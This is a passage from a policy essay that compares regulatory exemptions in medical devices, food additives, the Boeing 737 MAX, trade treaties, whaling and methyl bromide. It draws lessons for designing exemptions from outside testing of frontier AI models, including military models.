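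Some high-risk devices received the exemption even though Congress meant them to be fully tested. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, notes that 13 of Zuckerman's 80 devices belonged to the high-risk class. It also cites a government audit that found the FDA had cleared 228 submissions for high-risk devices through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007.

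Comparing devices within the 510(k) route avoids most of the problem with the totals. FDAnews reports that a 2023 study by Alexander Everhart and colleagues covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11% had a Class I or II recall. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices with no such predicates, according to the University of Minnesota, where Everhart did the work. MedTech Dive gives the same figure but compares these devices with the average device. With either comparison, the risk rises from roughly one in nine to one in five. Devices with older predicates were recalled less often, perhaps because faults in an old design have had time to show.

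*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) covers only Class I recalls. Of the 127 recalled devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices that relied on such a predicate had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall compared with matched controls. The uncertainty is wide (3.6 to 11.4), but even the low end is a large effect.

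These correlations don't establish that a recalled predicate causes the next recall. Some kinds of device may be hard to make safely, which could lead to recalls of both the predicate and the new device. Either way, a regulator can use the predicate's recall to decide which devices deserve a proper trial.

The FDA defends the route by saying that serious recalls are rare. In National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the agency compares fewer than 150 recalls in five years with the more than 120,000 devices that have gone through the route. Diana Zuckerman, the centre's president, replied that the problem is ongoing and relatively easy to identify. An expert quoted by RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, added that a recall can result from unforeseen events or a later change to a sound product, and that nobody can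 know in advance which predicates will fail. That is true, but many of the recalls in Kadakia's study were already known and unresolved when the new device used the recalled one as its predicate.

The number of devices is a better defence of these waivers. The FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and approved 31 through the full process, so requiring full approval for everything would multiply the number of full reviews by about ninety. Banning the use of recalled devices as predicates would also prevent a company that has redesigned a faulty pump from making the natural comparison with the original.

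The problem also affects devices that have full approval. Manufacturers change these devices through supplements, which often rest on little or no clinical data. Studies cited by Dubin and colleagues found medians from 6.5 to 50 supplements per device, enough to turn some into essentially different products. The trade publication Medtech Insight calls this accumulation of changes "device creep." Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire connecting an implanted defibrillator to the heart, reached patients through a supplement. It was prone to fracture, and Medtronic withdrew it in 2007.

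### Food ingredients that nobody has to report

A food company can decide for itself that its product is exempt. Since 1958 a new food additive has needed the FDA's approval unless qualified experts generally recognize it as safe for its intended use, an exemption known as GRAS. *From Voluntary To Mandatory*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that Congress had ingredients such as vinegar and flour in mind, but that companies came to apply the exemption to many newer substances without telling anyone. By 2011 at least 1,000 had entered the American food supply this way. The FDA has run a voluntary notice system since the late 1990s and had filed over 1,200 notices by March 2025.

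Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined who made the safety judgement in 451 voluntary notices from 1997 to 2012.

| Who judged the substance safe | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 13.3% |
| A panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 64.3% |
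| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0% |

Of the 290 panels, 225 included at least one of the same ten people, and one person sat on 128. A critic of the study replied in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* that people should be pleased to have such a distinguished toxicologist involved. Neltner and colleagues, half of whom worked for the campaigning charity Pew, accept that a conflict of interest does not prove a biased decision. They did not check whether any of the substances was unsafe. They also saw only the notices that companies chose to send, and the judgements that companies kept to themselves may have been weaker.

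One case in their study shows how little the exemption could require. In 2010, after reports of deaths and injuries, the FDA asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks for the safety judgement behind their products, but none had made one.

The FDA long held that compulsory notices would take too many resources and that acting after sale was enough protection, according to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). But in August 2026, the agency proposed to require the notices. One of its reasons, according to the law firm Covington (2026), was that it had learned too late about the use of tara flour, an ingredient linked to hundreds of illnesses in 2022.

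The proposal is weaker than the change of mind suggests. A company could sell a substance before and during the FDA's review. Failing to send a notice would not in itself make the food unlawful and would only give the FDA a reason to examine the substance sooner. Products already on sale would need only a short filing without safety data. Mondaq's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) cites the FDA's estimate that more than 1,000 substances might qualify. Full notices would become compulsory 18 months after a final rule took effect. The FDA was taking comments until 9 December 2026.

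At present, a company can still sell its product after asking the FDA to stop evaluating its notice. Under the proposal, that withdrawn notice would no longer satisfy the duty. The FDA says it cannot require approval because Congress wrote the exemption into the law.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 entered service in 1968. When Boeing launched the MAX version in 2011, it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the plane as a change to the existing design. The rules in principle require a changed aircraft to meet current safety standards, but parts unaffected by the change can meet older ones. Companies can also get exceptions where compliance would be impractical or add little safety. Similarity also helped Boeing sell the MAX, because pilots of the earlier 737 would need less training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's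 pilots had to train in a simulator.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessor, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. During development, engineers extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. It relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. After false sensor readings, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

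The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. By November 2016, Boeing held 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA has long delegated such work, and its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees. But an international team of aviation regulators found that Boeing did not present MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted, and that FAA staff would probably have examined the system more closely if they had understood it. In 2020, the House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight.

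A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. This is plausible, because Boeing's staff would have written much of the safety analysis either way. What the FAA knew about MCAS probably mattered more than whether the certificate was new or amended, though Boeing's wish to keep the MAX similar to earlier 737s gave it a reason to play MCAS down.

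Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and penalizes companies that put improper pressure on them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including on systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate the review of certain critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also requires the FAA to revise its rules for changed designs so that reviewers consider the whole aircraft.

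The 2020 US aircraft certification law also set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss it. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for them, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Boeing had again argued from similarity, saying that pilots might move between versions of the MAX and that different alerts could confuse them.

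### Who decides, what adds up and what happens after a failure

| | Who decides that the product qualifies | Do small changes add up? | What happens when the reference fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | The manufacturer picks the predicate, and FDA staff judge the comparison | Yes, because each device only has to match its own predicate | Later devices keep their clearance, and a recalled predicate usually stays valid |
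| Food ingredients | The manufacturer, often with experts it pays | They can, through new uses and larger amounts | Usually nothing until the FDA finds out and acts |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA, relying heavily on Boeing's staff | Yes, over five decades of versions | The older 737 had not failed; the danger lay in what was new |

Independent staff decide on medical devices, and the problems there come mostly from the rules they have to apply. The food exemption fails earlier, because the FDA cannot correct a decision it has never heard of. FAA officials had the power to refuse approval but lacked the facts.

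The MAX also shows the danger of relying too much on the choice of reference product. Its predecessor had a good safety record, so a rule against failed predicates would not have prevented the MAX's approval. Even after the Lion Air crash, when the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, the agency warned pilots but let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

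### A new AI model judged by an earlier one

An AI developer that uses the EU Code's relief for "similarly safe or safer" models argues from resemblance, as a medical device maker does in a 510(k) submission, but the developer measures the resemblance itself. Models that predate the Code can serve as references, much as devices that predate 1976 could under 510(k).

Suppose outsiders have tested a model that scores 20% on a test of dangerous laboratory skills, and a successor is exempt from outside testing if it scores no more than two points above a reference model. If the reference is always the previous release, the tenth successor can score 40% without outsiders having tested any of the ten. If the reference must be the last model that outsiders tested, a successor that scores above 22% must be tested. A fixed reference also makes the rise easier to measure. On a test with 200 questions,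 chance alone can move a score of 20% by five or six points either way, so the test can detect a rise of 20 points but not a rise of two.

Comparing benchmark scores would not have revealed a change like MCAS. A developer can give a model a longer memory, control of a computer or a thousand copies of itself to work with, all without changing its weights. Each change might look like a product update, but together they could make an attack on a computer network practical for the first time. The comparison should therefore cover the whole system that customers or staff will use, and the waiver should end if that system gains any new ability to act, even if its benchmark scores stay the same.

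The developer's knowledge of its own model is useful, but an outside body should make the final decision after seeing the evidence, including tests the developer started and abandoned. Under a rule modeled on the FDA's proposal on withdrawn notices, a developer that stopped an evaluation when it was going badly would still have to do the test.

If a reference model turns out to be dangerous, every model cleared by comparison with it should lose its exemption until someone has tested it. Retesting software is far easier than removing a medical implant, but finding the affected models requires a public register of which model relied on which. The 104 recalled medical devices that Kadakia's team found serving as predicates were the basis for clearing 265 later devices, and nobody could have traced those without records of the links.

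Clearances could also expire unless the company produces confirming data, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* suggests for medical AI. It found that recalls were uncommon but came early and mostly involved products without clinical validation. In a separate sample of 903 such devices, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 had been recalled, half of them within about 1.2 years. Most of these tools do one narrow job, such as reading scans, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a frontier model would fail. A frontier model may also be obsolete after 1.2 years, so an expiry date would be useful only if it came within months.

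The FDA clears thousands of medical devices a year, which is its argument for waiving tests on those that resemble approved ones. That argument is weaker for AI because only a few companies release frontier models. Outsiders could test every flagship model, with waivers limited to minor variants.

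## Treaties that permit exceptions: trade, whaling and methyl bromide

The best argument for allowing exceptions to a treaty is that they may be the only way to get some governments to join and stay. A regulator can force a device maker to test its product, but states join treaties voluntarily. A government that fears it will one day have to break a rule may refuse to join, or may leave when it needs to break the rule.

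### Why an escape clause needs a price

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) develops this argument for trade. An escape clause lets a country temporarily suspend its obligations without violating or leaving the agreement. In the paper's model, two governments agree to keep tariffs low, but neither knows how hard its own industries will press for protection in later years. Without an escape clause, a government that gives in even once sets off permanent retaliation. The clause lets it raise the tariff, pay a penalty and return to cooperation in the next period. The other government tolerates this because it may need the clause itself.

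Everything depends on the size of the penalty. A government compares it with the gain from breaking the rule this year and with the value of staying in the agreement. Suppose staying in is worth 8 to a government:

| Penalty for using the clause | Mild pressure (gain of 2) | Strong pressure (gain of 5) | Extreme pressure (gain of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
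| 4 | Complies | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 10 | Complies | Complies | Leaves the agreement |

A penalty of 1 hardly restrains anyone, and with a penalty of 10 the agreement ends at the first real crisis. A penalty of 4 gives up some cooperation in difficult years but preserves the agreement. This example is simpler than the model, in which the value of staying also depends on how often the other side uses the clause.

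A country that uses an escape clause pays the penalty openly to preserve its reputation, so no world government has to collect it. The international body only checks the payment and tells the other members. Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. If a deal will last for decades, each side bargains hard over its share, but both have less reason to hold out when they can get temporary relief later.

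Some exceptions in trade law are easier to use than others. Under the main escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that protects an industry with "safeguards" must compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. Antidumping duties, which a country can put on imports sold at less than fair value, require no compensation. Governments opened more than 2,900 antidumping investigations between 1995 and 2006, roughly nine times as many as for safeguards and anti-subsidy duties. The model predicts this heavier use of an easier exception, and the pattern suggests that closing one exemption is of little use if an easier one stays open.

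Rosendorff and Milner illustrate their theory with examples and leave a proper test to others. They attribute escape clauses to domestic pressures that leaders cannot foresee, which matter more in trade than in some other fields. They note that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, had no escape clause. An AI agreement would also face sudden pressure, for instance after a rival's breakthrough, but a single year's exemption from testing could do damage that no later payment would repair.

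### Testing whether flexibility brings countries in

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested the theory on the trade regime, using antidumping as their measure of flexibility. A country can use this exception only if it has a domestic system for investigating dumping, so they compared countries with and without one.

Simply comparing countries with and without antidumping systems would mislead, because a government that already plans to open its markets may set up such a system to calm its industries. The system would then be a result of the decision to liberalise. Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries joining the WTO were more likely to adopt one. Only countries that join make WTO tariff commitments, and they may differ from the rest, which creates a selection problem. Kucik and Reinhardt therefore modelled the choice to adopt a system together with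 the system's apparent effects.

After this correction, countries with an antidumping system were significantly more likely to join the WTO, agreed to tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. This supports the case for exemptions, because these countries did more as well as joining more often. But the correction relies on assumptions about why countries adopt such systems, and nobody can fully check those assumptions. A country with low ordinary tariffs is also less open than they suggest if it imposes many antidumping duties.

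The WTO's *Trade policy commitments and contingency measure* (2009) acknowledges that too much flexibility can undermine the value of commitments, while too little can make the rules politically unsustainable.

### More members or more demanding rules

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett predicted that environmental treaties would be either broad but shallow, with many members promising little, or deep but narrow, with few members promising a lot. According to VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions*, climate negotiations have confirmed this "with depressing regularity". Which kind achieves more depends on how many countries would join the deep one. If 100 countries with equal emissions each cut them by 3%, the total falls by 3%. A treaty that demands 20% cuts lowers the total by 4% if 20 countries join, but by only 2% if 10 do. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* (2002)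 showed that if we slightly relax the usual assumption about how rationally countries behave, they will often do better with a broad, shallow treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows how concessions can weaken an agreement. After the United States refused to ratify it, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon "sinks", such as forests that absorb carbon dioxide, as a condition of joining, and the other parties agreed. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, concludes that this raised participation but reduced the treaty's overall effect. Russia received emission rights well above what it was likely to need. Even with its concession, Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target, and it later withdrew. Barrett argues that a successful treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts. The UN's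 climate framework convention has nearly universal membership and perfect compliance, but it does not require any member to reduce emissions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that states may comply with treaties because they choose ones that are easy to keep. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, since an orchestra that rehearses less can make as few mistakes as before by choosing easier music.

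"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" measures a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, which is the same idea as additionality. By this measure, several famous treaties were shallow. SALT II, for example, allowed both sides to increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating. In one of the paper's examples, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% reduction, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support more than about 37%.

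Each exemption makes a treaty shallower, so compliance becomes easier and less informative. The argument's weakness is that measuring depth requires estimating what states would have done without the treaty, and Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates are crude.

The trade-off may also be milder than Barrett's early work implied. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on membership. Financial or technical help and dispute-settlement procedures both raised membership. The sample leaves out treaties that governments never concluded, perhaps because they found the monitoring unacceptable. Even so, negotiators should not assume that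 they must give up inspections to gain members. They could offer poorer countries money and trained testers before offering anyone an exemption.

### Whalers who licensed themselves

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Its founding treaty of 1946 allowed two exceptions. A government that objected within the time limit was not bound by the decision, and any government could issue its own citizens permits to kill whales for scientific research. Each government decided how many whales its permits covered and under what conditions. The Commission's scientists could review a research plan but could not block it, and whalers could sell the meat.

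Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Norway has kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Since then its whalers have caught about 200 to 750 minke whales a year. Iceland did not object in time, but it left the Commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan gave up its objection under pressure from the United States, which could bar countries that undermined the whaling rules from fishing in its waters. It then began a research programme in the Antarctic in the 1987–88 season. Like the industries that preferred antidumping duties, Japan switched to an exemption that was easier to use.

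The programme killed about 6,700 minke whales in 18 years, or roughly 370 a year. Australia later pointed out that Japan had killed only 840 whales for research in the 31 years before the moratorium, about 27 a year. A second programme, which began in 2005, roughly doubled the annual minke target to 850 and added fin and humpback whales. Japan came close to the minke target only at first, catching 853 in the first season but 103 in 2012–13, partly because protesters' ships got in the way.

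Australia sued Japan over its whaling programme in 2010, and in March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4. The judges accepted that the programme involved scientific research in a broad sense, but held that a state's own opinion did not settle whether it was killing whales "for purposes of" research. They asked instead whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims. They found that Japan had hardly considered methods that did not kill whales, had not justified its sample sizes, and had kept the same aims when it caught far fewer whales than planned. The programme also had no end date and had produced little published science. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

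The judgment stopped one season's hunt. In 2015 Japan stopped letting the Court hear disputes over marine life. It also began a new whaling programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and met the target each season. After the Commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

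The exemption therefore kept Japan in the treaty for three decades, as Rosendorff and Milner would expect, but the benefit is doubtful. After leaving, Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic, and in 2020 its whalers caught about 300 whales, roughly half as many as in the last years of research whaling. Japan's departure did less harm than its threat to leave had suggested, at least in the number of whales killed, though other members lost the chance to review its plans.

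The moratorium partly succeeded despite these exceptions. Whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year at the start of the 1980s. By the 2000s, objections and research permits together accounted for at most about 2,000 a year. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because many stocks were depleted and several countries had lost interest in whaling. The exceptions mattered most for the few countries that still wanted to hunt, which were the ones the ban had to restrain.

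### Farmers who had to apply every year

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi. Farmers injected it into soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and millers used it to kill pests in their mills. It also damages the ozone layer, so governments added it to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances. Industrial countries had to end most uses by 2005 and developing countries by 2015.

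The treaty allows exemptions for "critical uses". A group of growers first applies to its own government, which decides whether to nominate the use. A committee of technical experts from many countries reviews the nomination and recommends an amount, and then the parties decide together, usually for one year at a time. The government has to show that:

- losing the pesticide would significantly disrupt a market
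- no alternative is technically and economically feasible
- users are taking all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions
- existing stocks cannot meet the need
- a research programme is looking for substitutes

Industrial countries had used about 56,000 tonnes in 1991. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the parties approved exemptions of about 16,000 tonnes, so the treaty started with a very large hole. More than half of this went to the United States, whose approved amounts then fell every year:

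| Year | Approved for the United States | Share of its 1991 use |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 tonnes | 37% |
| 2007 | 6,749 tonnes | 26% |
| 2009 | 4,262 tonnes | 17% |
| 2011 | 2,055 tonnes | 8% |
| 2013 | 562 tonnes | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 tonnes | 1% |

The European Union had stopped using its methyl bromide exemptions by 2010, and the United States requested none after 2016. By the early 2020s, worldwide approvals had dropped to a few tens of tonnes a year, for a handful of uses such as young strawberry plants. Air samples support the official figures, showing that the atmospheric concentration of methyl bromide has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s. It cannot fall to zero, because the oceans and burning vegetation also release the gas.

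A country's power still affected how much it was allowed. The first American request was so large that the parties needed an extra meeting in March 2004 to settle it, and the United States got most of what it wanted. Environmentalists later sued the American government, arguing that it let companies use more methyl bromide than the parties' decisions allowed, given the stocks the companies already held. In 2006 a US appeals court held that the decisions were not law that American judges could enforce. Even so, the process worked, because each year the government had to defend the amount it requested in front of foreign experts and other governments, and asking for more than last time would have been hard to justify.

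Scholars of treaty depth are divided on the Protocol. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that its early limits on chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known ozone-depleting gases, mostly matched cuts that producers were making anyway. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft*, counts the Protocol among the few environmental treaties that succeed. The methyl bromide ban is a harder test of the treaty than those early limits, because thousands of growers were still asking for the pesticide when the ban took effect.

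### The same pesticide without a limit

A second exemption covers quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, in which exporters and port officials fumigate logs, grain, fruit and wooden packaging to keep pests from travelling with them. The exemption has no cap or end date, and nobody outside the country has to approve its use. Governments only report how much they use. Consumption under the exemption has stayed near 10,000 tonnes a year for most of this century and now accounts for nearly all legal use of methyl bromide.

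There is good reason to treat quarantine differently, since an invasive beetle can destroy a forest and a ship with a doubtful cargo can't wait a year for an international meeting. But the Protocol's experts have estimated that known alternatives could replace roughly a third of this use. The line between the two exemptions also depends on national definitions, so growers doing much the same thing had to prove their need every year in some countries but not in others. The United States has counted some soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine use, while Australia and Canada applied for critical-use exemptions to grow young strawberry plants.

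### What made the difference

| | Whaling objection | Research permit | Critical use of methyl bromide | Quarantine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The state, to itself | The state, to itself | The parties, after outside review | The state, to itself |
| For how long | Until the state withdraws it | As long as the state likes | Usually one year | Indefinitely |
| What proof | None | A research plan that others can criticise but not block | No feasible alternative, and a search for one | That the treatment fits the definition |
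| What it costs | Criticism and possible sanctions | The same, partly offset by sales of meat | An annual application, research and public scrutiny | Reporting |
| What happened | Norway still hunts | Japan's research catch rose far above its earlier level | Approvals fell by more than 99% | Little change |

Critical-use approvals may have fallen because farmers found substitutes for methyl bromide. Other fumigants, steam, resistant rootstocks and growing plants without soil gradually replaced it for most crops. Without these alternatives, the parties would probably have kept approving thousands of tonnes, whatever the procedure.

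Substitutes must explain much of the decline, but they don't explain everything. Quarantine users had alternatives for some of their work yet hardly cut back, although switching was harder for them because the importing country must accept the new treatment. Whale meat also had substitutes, and Japan's annual consumption fell from more than 200,000 tonnes in the early 1960s to a few thousand by the 2010s, yet the research hunts continued. The critical-use rules also encouraged the search for substitutes, since growers had to show research into them to get another year's exemption. Annual review most likely made users adopt alternatives sooner, but one chemical and one whaling treaty are too few to show how much sooner.

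The treaties also differed in the consequences of leaving. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in controlled substances with countries outside it, so a government unhappy with a decision had a reason to stay and apply again. Japan could leave the Whaling Commission without losing any comparable trade.

### A critical-use exemption for AI testing

A testing agreement could copy the critical-use procedure almost directly. A developer that could not run a required test would apply to its government. If the government supported the request, an international panel of testers would review it, and the other parties would decide. The exemption would cover one model and one test, and would expire after a few months. The developer would have to show what it had done in the meantime to make the test possible. Someone other than the developer would judge whether its search for an outside evaluator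 was genuine, whereas under the EU Code the developer judges this itself.

AI testing differs in that a developer without a test for loss of control may have no substitute to switch to, because nobody has invented a good one. An exemption renewed repeatedly for that reason would resemble the quarantine exemption. The parties could limit what the developer does with the model while the exemption lasts, for example by prohibiting the developer from connecting it to the internet or using it to help build its successor. These limits would also impose the burden that Rosendorff and Milner think an escape clause needs, and would impose it on the developer that benefits from the exemption.

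Retaliation, the usual remedy in trade, would not work for AI safety testing. If one country raises a tariff, its partner can raise another in return and recover some of the loss. But if one country skipped a safety test and another responded by skipping its own, the danger would only grow, and in models of AI races, this would give everyone a reason to go faster. Requiring the first country to restrict use of the untested system, or to pay into a fund for independent testing, avoids this.

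The ozone procedure would need adapting for AI testing. Governments usually submitted requests more than a year before the growing season, which is too slow for a developer that releases several models a year. A standing panel could decide within weeks, provided that unanswered requests count as refused. Emergencies need a separate rule. Under the ozone procedure, a country can use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency without prior approval and explain its decision to the other parties afterwards. A similar allowance could let a developer release an untested security fix during a cyberattack, as long as testing followed within days.

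Independent experts would be hard to find. Some members of the methyl bromide committee had ties to the industries that used the chemical, because those industries had most of the expertise, and AI has even fewer qualified people outside the companies. Publishing the panel's reasoning, with only the dangerous details removed, would let others check for favouritism. A powerful government could still demand a special deal, as the United States did over the minimum tax, but it would have to ask again whenever the deal expired, with the earlier reasons on record.

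### Military models

The critical-use procedure for methyl bromide depends on evidence that governments have been willing to share with other countries, such as the number of hectares planted with tomatoes and which fumigants had failed. A defence ministry will not share a model that finds weaknesses in enemy networks, or even a list of what the model can do. Outside review is therefore weakest for military models, which governments may also be most tempted to exempt.

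A treaty could let each state decide for itself which AI systems are exempt as military, as the EU does in practice by excluding exclusively military systems from the AI Act. The trade treaty GATT similarly lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Governments used this clause sparingly for decades, but in 2018 the United States relied on it to defend tariffs on steel and aluminium, including metal from its allies, and argued that no panel could question its judgment. WTO panels rejected the defence in 2022, but the United States kept the tariffs. An AI agreement with the same wording would probably exempt any model that a government chose to call military.

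Negotiators could drop the requirement for proof but keep the other features of the critical-use exemption. Each state would declare how much computing power its exempt military models use, up to an agreed ceiling, and the declaration would lapse every year unless the state renewed it. In the earlier spending-floor example, a ceiling at half the budget would have stopped Developer C from moving more work into its defence division, without anyone inspecting that work. Inspectors would need to count chips and power supplies at known sites, but they would not need to see what ran on the chips. Hidden data centres would remain a problem, as they would for any agreement.

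The exemption should release military models only from testing by foreigners. A domestic body with security clearance would still test them, and the government would certify each year that the tests had been done. The certificate would be weak evidence for other states, but it would require a named official to sign a statement that a leak or an accident could prove false.

The exemption should also end before a military model, or a version of it, is supplied to civilian customers or used to build a commercial model. The developer would first have to put it through the ordinary tests. Otherwise developers could use defence contracts to bring untested models to market, much as whalers used research hunts to sell whale meat.
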